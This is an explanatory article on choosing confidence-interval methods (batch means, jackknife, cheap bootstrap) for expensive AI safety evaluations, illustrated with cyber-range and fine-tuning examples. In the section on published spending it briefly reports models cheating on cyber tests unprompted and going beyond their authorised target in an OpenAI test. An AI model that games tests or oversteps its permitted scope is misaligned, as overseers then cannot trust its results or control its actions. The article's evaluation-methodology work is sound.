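# Choosing batch-means, jackknife or cheap-bootstrap confidence intervals for expensive AI safety evaluations

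## Scores, targets and confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range of values computed from data so that it will contain an unknown quantity with a stated reliability, usually 95%. AI safety evaluations need such intervals because their results depend partly on luck. Testers put a model, or an agent built on one, through a set of situations and record how often it does something it should not, such as deleting a file without permission. Other situations, or a second attempt at the same ones, would have given a somewhat different count. More attempts reduce the role of luck, but they can be expensive because an agent may work for hours on one task and a person may then have to read through what it did. Batch means, the batched jackknife and the cheap bootstrap are among the methods statisticians have developed to get an interval from a small number of expensive computations. All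 three are variations on the ordinary interval for an average.

### Scores and targets

A run is one expensive execution, and evaluators count their budget in runs (the next section explains a second meaning of "run"). Each run yields a numerical score, often 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 if it did not. The same agent in the same situation can score 0 on one run and 1 on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) attributes this variation to how models sample their output, hardware, evaluation procedures and randomness in the environment, and criticizes evaluation pipelines for often treating models as deterministic functions anyway.

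The target is the unknown quantity that the interval should contain, and the evaluator has to choose it. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy requires a longer interval because the test questions are then themselves a sample. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For safety, generalized accuracy is usually the relevant target, because deployed agents also face situations that their testers didn't write.

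A small data set will serve as the running example. It is invented. An evaluator writes twelve scenarios in which an agent could break a rule and runs each scenario five times. The violations per scenario are

0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 5, 0, 1, 4, 0, 3, 2

which makes 18 violations in 60 runs, a rate of 0.30. The target is the agent's violation rate over all scenarios of the kind that these twelve represent.

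### Standard error, half-length and coverage

Had the evaluator repeated the whole study, the rate would have come out at 0.25, perhaps, or 0.37. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such imagined repetitions. Nobody can observe it directly from one study, but for the average of n independent scores it follows from the spread of the scores themselves:

standard error = s / √n

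where s is the standard deviation of the scores in the sample. In the invented data s is 0.462 and n is 60, so the standard error is 0.060. The square root is what makes precision costly. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed (bell-shaped), even when each score is only a 0 or a 1. A normal quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so the textbook 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval's half-length, which is half the distance between its two ends, is therefore 1.96 standard errors.

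The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many uses. Gerbing explains in *Confidence Interval*, a set of university slides, that the target stays fixed while each new sample has a different average, which shifts the interval, and a different spread, which changes its width. Coverage is how often the interval contains the target over repetitions of the whole study. An analyst who asks for 95% sets the nominal coverage, but the actual coverage can be lower, and a single interval doesn't show whether it is.

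Measuring actual coverage requires cases where the truth is known, which usually means simulation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, picked 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 artificial data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes, built intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time, one and a half times the intended 5%. With fewer questions it did worse.

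### Why an estimated spread needs a t critical value

The multiplier 1.96 would be correct if the evaluator knew the true spread of the scores. But the evaluator estimates the spread from the same data, and a small sample often gives too low an estimate. For example, five scores that happen to fall close together produce a small s and an interval that is too short. A larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, corrects for this. The course notes *Confidence Intervals and Bounds When σ is Unknown* explain that the smaller the sample, the heavier the tails must be to keep the intended coverage.

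The heaviness of the t distribution's tails depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. When n numbers vary around their own average, there are n − 1 degrees of freedom, because the deviations sum to zero and the last one therefore follows from the others. The t critical value is the multiplier that gives 95% coverage for a given number of degrees of freedom. *Critical Points of the t-Distribution* lists it for 4, 5 and 11 degrees of freedom, and *Percentage Points of Student's t Distribution*, which runs to 120, covers 59.

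| Numbers whose spread is estimated | Degrees of freedom | t critical value | Half-length relative to 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.776 | 1.42 times |
| 6 | 5 | 2.571 | 1.31 times |
| 12 | 11 | 2.201 | 1.12 times |
| 60 | 59 | 2.001 | 1.02 times |

The correction hardly matters with sixty numbers, but with five it makes the interval 42% longer. Leaving it out is then a serious mistake, because for normally distributed data an interval from five numbers that uses 1.96 covers the target only about 88% of the time. Methods that use few computations fall in the top rows of this table, so much of the extra length of their intervals comes from the multiplier.

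For the invented data the half-length is 2.001 × 0.060, or 0.12. The interval is 0.30 ± 0.12, from 0.18 to 0.42.

That calculation treats the 60 scores as independent. They may not be, since five scenarios produced no violations and one produced a violation on every run. A later section tests this assumption.

### What length and coverage mean for a decision

Suppose the developer has decided to release the agent only if its violation rate is below 0.25. The estimate is 0.30, but the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42, so the developer can't tell whether the true rate is below the limit. If the limit were 0.50, the whole interval would lie below it and the developer could release the agent. For the interval to exclude 0.25 at the same observed rate, its half-length would have to fall under 0.05, which takes roughly 320 independent runs instead of 60. At $100 per run, the extra runs would cost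 about $26,000. Evaluators therefore care which method gives the shortest interval for a given budget.

A short interval is useful only when coverage holds. If the interval is long, the decision-maker can at least see that the question is open, and can pay for more runs or hold the release back. But a developer who gets a short interval that misses the target has no sign of the error and acts on the result as if it were settled.

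Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the ordinary interval, which treats problems as independent, on real model outputs. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The interval covered the target 99% of the time when the problems came from 100 templates, but 51% of the time when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The true standard deviation of the score rose from 2.65 percentage points to 9.24, but the average length of the interval stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points throughout, so a reader could not tell from the reported intervals that the second design was less precise.

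An interval can also be too wide to be useful. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains the violation rate but gives no information about it. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) found a similar tradeoff between coverage and length among methods for small samples. Some methods "severely undercovered", others had "severely long intervals", and two consistently fell in between. The usual solution is to require nominal coverage first and compare lengths only among the methods that achieve it.

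The interval score combines an interval's length and its accuracy into one number, where lower is better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) ranks methods partly by this score. In its standard form, the score is the interval's length plus, if the interval misses the true value, a penalty proportional to the distance by which it misses. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times that distance. If the true rate is 0.35, an interval from 0.18 to 0.42 scores 0.24. An interval from 0.27 to 0.33 is a quarter as long but misses by 0.02, so it scores 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86. Arawjo also reports each method's worst coverage across the simulated scenarios, because a good average score can hide a few very bad cases.

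### From bare scores to software

For most of the history of language-model evaluation, people published scores without uncertainty estimates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic, did most to set out an alternative. Miller asks evaluators to treat an evaluation as an experiment, with its questions drawn from a large unseen population, and to print the standard error in parentheses under each score. In an invented example, a model scores 65.5% (0.7%) on 5,000 mathematics questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 64.1% to 66.9%. Miller also recommends analysing the question-by-question differences when two models answer the same questions,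 and adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups. He warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were separate draws, which is what produced the interval of 0.30 ± 0.12.

Most of this advice depends on having many questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference between two models, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. The figures behind the example are fictional, though he considers them reasonable. Running a thousand multiple-choice questions takes an afternoon, but running that many agent tasks may be impractical when each takes hours.

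In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that AI companies now draw error bars more often but usually make them one standard error long in each direction, often without a label. Such bars have only about 68% coverage. The only report with 95% intervals that Arawjo had come across was by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, draft guidance from NIST recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors.

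*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library, released in July 2026, that takes a table of scores with one row per test item and computes an interval or a comparison between models in one function call. Reporting a single accuracy number per model is still the dominant practice, according to Chandrahas, who used the library to re-examine a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Only the overall accuracies were public, so the analysis could not match the models question by question, but Chandrahas argues that a matched analysis would if anything find fewer doubtful gaps. One of the library's own checks tests coverage on 200 simulated data sets, which is too few to distinguish 95% reliably from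 the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found. Arawjo's package, evalstats, goes further by picking the interval method from the type and number of scores, and it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### The bootstrap and the jackknife

The formula s / √n works for an average. When a more complicated statistic has no formula, analysts recompute it on altered versions of the data.

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, samples with replacement from the original data to create new data sets of the same size, called resamples. It recomputes the statistic on each resample and uses the variation among these values to estimate how much the statistic would vary if the whole study were repeated.

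The jackknife recomputes the statistic once for each data point, leaving that point out. The results differ only slightly because any two of the reduced data sets are nearly the same, so the method scales up the differences to obtain a standard error.

The bootstrap and the jackknife both ordinarily require many recomputations. The most common bootstrap interval, the percentile bootstrap, sorts the recomputed values and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as its ends. Few values fall that far out in the tails, so the method needs many resamples. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), which describes another software package, gives 1,000 resamples as an example, which leaves 25 values beyond each end; Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000. With 20 resamples, only half a value on average would lie beyond each end, and the interval would depend heavily on chance. The jackknife, by design, requires one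 recomputation per data point, so the invented data would need 60.

Drawing more resamples does not make up for a small sample, either, because every resample comes from the same few scores. It only reduces the randomness of the resampling. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every setting, and he advises against using them with fewer than 100 items.

Bootstrapping a plain average takes only arithmetic on stored scores, and a laptop can recompute the average thousands of times in a second. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in this case because the formula gives the standard error directly. The number of recomputations becomes a problem when each one requires retraining a model or repeating a whole evaluation pipeline, since 1,000 resamples then require 1,000 such runs.

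## What one run costs and what it produces

Evaluators use the word "run" for two different things. One is a single attempt by an agent at a task such as a hacking exercise, which yields one more score. The other is a repeat of a whole procedure, such as fine-tuning a model on an altered training set and then testing it, to see how far the estimate would have moved if the training data had been slightly different. Batch means, the batched jackknife and the cheap bootstrap save money only when runs are of the second kind. A run is of the second kind if recomputing the result from a different selection of the data would mean using the model again.

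### Case A: a run yields one more score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

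Those ten attempts produced three scores of 1 and seven of 0. The ordinary t interval for the success rate is 0.30 ± 0.35. Its lower end is negative, which is impossible for a success rate, and a later section deals with that problem. Once the attempts are finished, calculating an interval takes only arithmetic, so even 1,000 bootstrap resamples would not require an agent to attack the network again.

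The same holds for statistics more complicated than an average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. To show the uncertainty, AISI resampled both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, using only scores it already had.

Since recomputation takes almost no compute here, an evaluator with independent scores gains nothing by grouping them into batches. Suppose 60 independent scores have a true standard deviation of σ. Grouping them into six batches of ten doesn't change their overall average. Each batch average has a standard deviation of σ/√10, so the average of all six has a standard error of σ/√60, the same as without batches. But the evaluator must estimate the spread from six batch averages instead of 60 scores, which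 leaves 5 degrees of freedom instead of 59.

For normally distributed scores the expected half-length is

t × c × σ/√60

where t is the critical value and c is a factor slightly below 1, because a sample standard deviation is on average a little smaller than the true one. With six batches, t is 2.571 and c is 0.952, so the product is 2.45. Without grouping, t is 2.001 and c is 0.996, which gives 1.99. The interval from six batches is therefore about 23% longer on average. The same calculation for other groupings gives:

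| Number of batches | Scores in each | t critical value | t × c | Length relative to no grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no grouping) | 1 | 2.001 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 2 | 2.045 | 2.03 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 5 | 2.201 | 2.15 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.571 | 2.45 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.303 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 30 | 12.706 | 10.14 | 5.09 |

The ordinary interval is batch means with one score per batch. With six batches, the evaluator would need about 90 scores to get the same expected half-length that the ordinary interval gets from 60. At $100 per run, the extra 30 runs would cost $3,000. The half-length also varies more from one study to the next, typically by about 32% of its average with six batches, compared with 9% without grouping.

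One good reason to group scores is that they may not be independent. The later section on correlated scores covers this.

### Case B: a run repeats the procedure on altered data

Suppose a developer wants to know how capable a model could become at hacking if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small, specialised data set). Its testers collect 600 worked examples, fine-tune the model on them and measure its success rate on a test. Another team that collected 600 examples of the same kind would have got a somewhat different model and success rate. The stored test scores contain no information about this variation because they all come from one fine-tuned model. To measure it, the testers have to alter the 600 examples, fine-tune again and repeat the test, so each bootstrap resample requires one fine-tuning run.

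The same problem comes up when testers use a program to search for the prompt that gets a model's best performance on a set of development tasks. The search might have produced a different prompt with different tasks, so each resample of the tasks requires a new search. The problem also comes up in automated grading. People label 2,000 transcripts as violations or not, and a classifier trained on those labels grades another 100,000. The resulting violation rate depends partly on which 2,000 transcripts people labelled, and the evaluator can find out how much only by retraining the classifier.

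*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Expensive Black-Box Models* (Lam, 2023) states the problem in general form. The data X₁, …, Xₙ come from an unknown distribution P. The target is ψ(P), where ψ is the whole procedure that turns a distribution into a number. The natural estimate is ψ(P̂ₙ), where P̂ₙ is the distribution that gives each observed data point weight 1/n. In the fine-tuning example, P is the source of the worked examples, P̂ₙ is the set of 600, and ψ is the fine-tuning and the test together.

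Lam assumes that ψ is expensive to compute for any distribution and that it is a black box, meaning the analyst can feed in data and read off the result but has no formula for how the result responds to a small change in the data. Such a formula would let the analyst calculate the standard error directly, without further runs. The usual alternatives are the bootstrap and the jackknife, and the jackknife would take 600 fine-tunings here.

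In *Statistically Optimal Uncertainty Quantification for Expensive Black-Box Models*, He and Lam (2024) study this setting by fixing a budget of runs and asking how to get the shortest interval from it. The analyst first chooses which altered data sets to run the procedure on, then chooses a formula that combines the results into an interval. The methods differ in the first choice. For instance, batch means splits the data into separate groups, while the cheap bootstrap draws resamples. Their theorem on the shortest interval, covered in a later section, compares intervals that use the same number of runs, so it doesn't apply to an evaluator who can easily recompute an average a million times.

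He and Lam count runs rather than dollars because they assume that a run costs about the same whatever data go into it. Their examples come from regression and simulation. In one of Lam's simulations, the data are past service times at a queue and the target is the long-run average waiting time. The simulation has to run for a long time before the average settles, and this takes about as long with service times from 100 customers as from 10,000.

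The assumption suits the grading example well, since most of the cost may lie in applying the classifier to 100,000 transcripts, however many labels it learned from. It suits fine-tuning less well. If the testers go through the training examples a fixed number of times, training on a sixth of the examples takes about a sixth of the computation. Suppose fine-tuning on all 600 examples costs $600 and each test costs $400. Six runs on full-sized resamples then cost $6,000, while six runs on separate batches of 100 examples cost $3,000, even though the number of runs is the same. But 100 examples may produce a weaker model than 600, in which case the batch results wouldn't measure what the developer wanted to know.

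Whether an evaluation belongs to case A or case B can also depend on the target. If the developer is about to release one particular fine-tuned model, the target is that model's success rate, and the evaluator needs only more attempts by that model. If the developer wants to know what outsiders could achieve by fine-tuning on data of this kind, the choice of training examples adds uncertainty that an interval computed from one model's test scores would leave out, however many attempts the model made.

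### Case C: each repetition is a noisy average

The success rate of a fine-tuned model is itself an estimate, because the model makes only a limited number of attempts at the test. Repeating the procedure on the same data would give a different answer. Lam calls the noise from the attempts aleatory uncertainty and the uncertainty from the data epistemic. With n data points and R attempts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

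σ²/n + τ²/R

where σ² measures how strongly the result depends on the data and τ² is the variance of a single attempt's score.

In an invented example, a model fine-tuned on 600 examples succeeds in 30% of 50 attempts. A yes/no score with that success rate has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the attempts contribute 0.21/50 = 0.0042 to the variance of the measured rate. If the choice of training examples contributes another 0.0016 (a standard deviation of four percentage points), the overall standard error is the square root of 0.0058, or 7.6 points. Collecting four times as many training examples would reduce it only to 6.8 points, while making four times as many attempts would reduce it to 5.1.

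Each resample now needs its own set of attempts, so a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples and 50 attempts each would take 50,000 attempts. At $85 per attempt, a price that AISI has paid on its ranges, that comes to $4.25 million before any fine-tuning costs. Six repetitions would take 300 attempts and cost $25,500, which is why low-budget methods matter most here. The noise also complicates the bootstrap, which compares each resampled result with the result on the full data. Lam points out that the full-data result is now noisy too. If the analyst takes it from the same attempts that produced the published estimate, the two are no longer independent. The section on the cheap bootstrap covers a version for noisy runs.

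Lam also notes that the problem is simpler when noise from the attempts dominates. With 10 attempts instead of 50, the attempts would contribute 0.021 to the variance, or 93% of the total. The ordinary standard error computed from the ten scores would then be only about 4% too small, so the evaluator should pay for more attempts before paying to repeat the fine-tuning.

Strictly speaking, most evaluations that repeat a fine-tuning belong to case C, since the fine-tuned model's score nearly always comes from a finite number of attempts. They come close to case B when each repetition includes enough attempts to make the noise negligible, as He and Lam's theory requires. The grading classifier is a clearer example of case B if its training involves no randomness, because retraining it on the same labels then gives the same classifier, and the stored transcripts it grades don't change.

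### What published evaluations spend

Many safety evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 are examples of case A. The most expensive attempts described here were at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run and that an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in that headline cost about $50, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

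Attempts at The Last Ones are cheaper. AISI gave each model ten, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write, and developers charge by them). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of an attempt that uses the whole allowance at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparable figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, are $46 and $1.19. Multiplying the number of attempts by these costs gives a rough bill for each model:

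| Range and model | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 | $429 (median) | $4,700 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | $168 (median) | $2,000 |
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | $85 | $850 |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | 10 | $46 | $460 |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10 | $1.19 | $12 |

These totals cover only model usage. Zero Energy also took five months to design, build and secure, so a second range of that kind would probably cost far more than another dozen attempts at the first. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it has so few ranges.

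The shorter tasks allow many more attempts. In the comparison with downloadable models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 of these tasks, or 350 attempts per model, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic tests its models on 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in the public benchmark Cybench. The summary page *Cybench* lists 30 trials per challenge (1,050 in all) for each of three earlier Claude models and 10 per challenge (350 in all) for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt.

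Some safety evaluations count misbehaviour rather than success. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI found GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 cyber test runs, or 14.1%, without being prompted to. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 14.1% ± 3.1 points. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A 0% rate is more reassuring when it comes from more attempts, as the section on rare scores discusses.

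Evaluators report uncertainty in different ways. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes 95% confidence intervals for success rates on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. AISI's time-horizon chart has bootstrap bands covering the central 95% of resampled values. Its charts for The Last Ones shade the area between the worst and best runs.

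A band from the worst run to the best shows how much individual runs vary, so it isn't a confidence interval for the average. Adding runs can widen the band but never narrow it, whereas it tends to narrow a confidence interval. If no two runs tie, a new run has a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1) of falling within the range of n earlier ones, which is 88% for 15 runs and 67% for five. In AISI's April chart, three of the models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. Their bands could therefore narrow after 10 million tokens even if the models became no more consistent. AISI uses a dashed line to mark where the number of runs drops.

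With only ten attempts per model, luck can also strongly affect comparisons between models. After the first test of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. A t interval for the difference is 30 ± 47 percentage points, so on this range alone the improvement could be chance. (The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had failed to complete it.) If the observed rates stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 22 attempts per version. That would take 24 more attempts, or about $2,000 at $85 each, and batching or resampling the existing 20 scores could not replace them.

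Lowering the token limit could free money for the extra attempts, but it would change what the evaluation measures. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the limit. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100. Even so, AISI considered its samples too small to estimate success rates precisely. A lower limit would have allowed larger samples and narrower intervals, but those intervals would have been for the models' success rates at that lower limit.

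## Batch means and the batched jackknife

With six fine-tuning runs, a developer using batch means splits the examples into six equal batches and trains on one batch per run. The batched jackknife uses the same batches but trains on all except one, leaving out a different batch each run. The two methods give the same interval when the statistic is an average, but they can give very different intervals when it depends on the amount of data, as a fine-tuned model's success rate usually does.

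### Batch means

Batch means takes four steps:

1. Divide the n data points into K batches of equal size.
2. Compute the statistic separately on each batch, which takes K runs.
3. Calculate the average of the K results and their standard deviation, S.
4. Report the average ± t × S/√K, where t is the critical value for K − 1 degrees of freedom.

This is the ordinary t interval with batch results in place of scores. It has the right coverage if the batch results are independent, roughly normal and centred on the target. S/√K estimates the standard error directly, so the evaluator doesn't need a formula for the statistic's variability. Lam points out that two runs are enough for a valid interval, although a very wide one.

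In the invented data, the twelve scenarios can serve as the batches. Their violation rates are

0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.4

The average is 0.30, as before, and S is 0.346. Dividing S by √12 gives a standard error of 0.10. With 11 degrees of freedom, t is 2.201, so the interval is 0.30 ± 0.22, from 0.08 to 0.52.

The interval that treated all 60 scores as independent was 0.30 ± 0.12. If the scores were independent, grouping them into twelve batches would lengthen the interval by about 8% on average. Here the grouping lengthened it by 84%, because the scenarios differ from one another much more than chance would explain. This makes scenarios the right batches, for reasons given in the section on correlated scores.

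### How many batches to use

Simulation researchers developed batch means to handle dependent data, not to save runs. Suppose an analyst simulates a queue and records how long each customer waits. A customer who arrives during a busy spell waits a long time, and so does the next one. The formula s/√n gives a standard error that is too small, because a thousand consecutive waits contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. Averages over long consecutive batches of waits are nearly independent, because only customers near a boundary share a busy spell with customers in the next batch.

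The analyst still has to choose the batch size. *Thirty Years of "Batch Size Effects"* (Nelson, 2011) describes a widely used algorithm that George Fishman published in 1978. The algorithm starts with one observation per batch and tests whether neighbouring batches are correlated. If they are, it doubles the batch size and tests again, and it fails if fewer than eight batches remain. This and similar algorithms were designed to find the largest number of batches that still gave a valid interval, because more batches mean more degrees of freedom.

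Bruce Schmeiser found in *Batch Size Effects in the Analysis of Simulation Output* (1982) that an analyst who uses fewer batches than that maximum loses a lot with fewer than ten and little with more than 30. He assumed that the batch averages are exactly independent and normal, so that adding batches doesn't harm coverage. In this case, using too few batches does the most harm. Even then, according to figures that Nelson reproduces, going from ten batches to 61 shortens the expected interval by only 9%, and an unlimited number would shorten it by 11%. The length also becomes more predictable, as its standard deviation falls from 24% of its average with ten batches to 13% with 30.

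Schmeiser therefore usually recommends 10 to 30 batches. *The Batch Means Method*, a chapter of an online simulation textbook, repeats his advice, while *Batch Means* (2006), a set of slides for another textbook, recommends 64. The difference matters little if the batches stay long enough to be independent, since going from 30 batches to 61 shortens the interval by about 2%. Nelson warns against reading Schmeiser's result as a rule that 30 batches are always right. If the simulation is too short, no number of batches gives a valid interval, and a valid interval may still be too long to support a decision.

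Schmeiser's analyst could regroup the same observations as often as he liked. But a developer who has to fine-tune a model on every batch needs ten to 30 runs for ten to 30 batches, and each later run shortens the interval less. Going from six batches to ten shortens the expected interval by 10%, and going from ten to 30, which triples the number of runs, shortens it by another 8%.

### The batched jackknife

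Quenouille introduced the ordinary jackknife in 1949 to reduce bias, and Tukey extended it in 1958 to estimate variance (*Jackknife Methods*, a chapter of online course notes). The batched jackknife leaves out one of K batches at a time instead of one of n data points, so it needs K recomputations instead of n.

Let ψᵢ be the result computed on all the data except batch i. Like the ordinary jackknife, the method has to scale up the small differences between these K results. It first converts each one into a pseudo-value:

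Jᵢ = Σψⱼ − (K − 1)ψᵢ

where Σψⱼ is the sum of all K results. It then treats the pseudo-values exactly as batch means treats batch results. The interval is their average ± t × S/√K, where S is now the standard deviation of the pseudo-values and t again has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The average of the pseudo-values equals the average of the ψᵢ, while their spread is K − 1 times as large.

If the statistic is an average, the pseudo-values are simply the batch averages. Let mᵢ be the average of batch i and m the average of all the data. The proof takes two lines:

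ψᵢ = (Km − mᵢ)/(K − 1), and these K results add up to Km.

Therefore Jᵢ = Km − (Km − mᵢ) = mᵢ.

In the invented data, the sixth scenario produced five violations. Leaving it out gives a rate of 13/55, or 0.236, and a pseudo-value of 12 × 0.30 − 11 × 13/55 = 1, which is the scenario's own rate. Leaving out a scenario with no violations gives a rate of 18/55, or 0.327, and a pseudo-value of 0. The batched jackknife therefore also gives 0.30 ± 0.22.

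The jackknife is more useful when each data point affects several terms in the statistic. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures how much a frontier model's analysis of the same customer feedback changes when the model repeats the task, using the average distance between all pairs of runs. Ten runs would make 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so the distances are not independent and the usual standard error, s/√45, would be wrong. The researchers instead delete one complete run at a time, recompute the average distance and use the jackknife standard error in a t interval. This is case A, so the jackknife handles the dependence between pairs but saves no runs.

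### Bias from small batches

Many statistics are biased in small samples, meaning they are too high or too low on average. The bias is often about b/n, where n is the number of data points and b is a constant.

Each batch contains n/K points, so each batch result has a bias of Kb/n. Averaging the K results leaves this bias unchanged because they all share it. A leave-one-batch-out result uses (K − 1)n/K points, so its bias is Kb/((K − 1)n). With six batches, the bias is 6 times that of the full-data estimate for batch means and 1.2 times for the batched jackknife.

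One further run, on the full data, allows the jackknife to remove most of the remaining bias. If ψ̂ is the full-data result, the classical version defines the pseudo-values as

Jᵢ = Kψ̂ − (K − 1)ψᵢ

The first term has a bias of K × b/n. The second subtracts (K − 1) × Kb/((K − 1)n), which is also Kb/n, so the two cancel and only smaller bias terms remain. The pseudo-values have the same spread as in the K-run version but a different centre. Less bias doesn't guarantee a much better estimate. In *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), a jackknife over a fixed number of sections made a variance estimate unbiased, but the estimate's mean squared error shrank no faster than without the jackknife as the computing budget grew.

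Sectioning also uses one extra run, but more simply. It computes the K batch results as batch means does, centres the interval at ψ̂ and measures the spread of the batch results around ψ̂ instead of around their own average. The resulting interval is never shorter than the one from batch means, because

S²(sectioning) = S²(batch means) + K/(K − 1) × (average of batch results − ψ̂)²

The last term is zero for an average. For other statistics, it grows when the batches are too small for their estimates to match the full-data estimate. *Confidence Intervals for Quantiles Using Sectioning When Applying Variance-Reduction Techniques* (Nakayama, 2014) also tests a hybrid that centres the interval at ψ̂ but keeps the shorter half-length from batch means.

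The fine-tuning example from the previous section shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a model fine-tuned on n examples has an average success rate of 0.40 − 12/n. That is 0.28 with 100 examples, 0.376 with 500 and 0.38 with 600. Training costs $1 per example and each test costs $400, as before. With six batches of 100 examples, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Runs | Cost | Average centre of the interval | Error if the target is 0.40 | Error if the target is 0.38 |
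|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch means | 6 | $3,000 | 0.280 | −12 points | −10 points |
| Sectioning | 7 | $4,000 | 0.380 | −2 points | 0 |
| Batched jackknife, K-run version | 6 | $5,400 | 0.376 | −2.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Batched jackknife, classical version | 7 | $6,400 | 0.400 | 0 | +2 points |

The last two columns differ because the developer could have either of two targets. In the theory, the target is the result the procedure would give with unlimited data, which is 0.40 here, and only the classical jackknife is centred on it. But a developer who wants to know what an outsider could achieve with 600 examples has a target of 0.38. For that developer, the classical jackknife's bias correction is an error, because it extrapolates to more data than the outsider would have.

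Batch means does badly on either question. If the choice of examples gives the full-data result a standard error of four points, the interval's average half-length with six batches is about ten points. This is as large as the bias, so a nominal 95% interval would contain 0.38 slightly less than half the time. Sectioning is centred correctly, but the ten-point gap between the small models and the full one makes its interval about 50% longer than that of batch means. The K-run jackknife costs $1,400 more than sectioning, but it is almost correctly centred and its interval is about a third shorter.

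If the developer can do only six runs in total, sectioning and the classical jackknife are limited to five batches. That leaves four degrees of freedom instead of five and makes the interval about 7% longer on average, even when bias is negligible.

### Quantiles

Quantiles are harder for both methods to handle. The 0.95-quantile of a set of completion times, for example, is the time that 95% of them don't exceed. Safety regulators use quantiles because they describe bad cases rather than typical ones. Nakayama cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which lets a nuclear plant operator demonstrate compliance by showing, with 95% confidence, that the 0.95-quantile of a certain output is below a limit.

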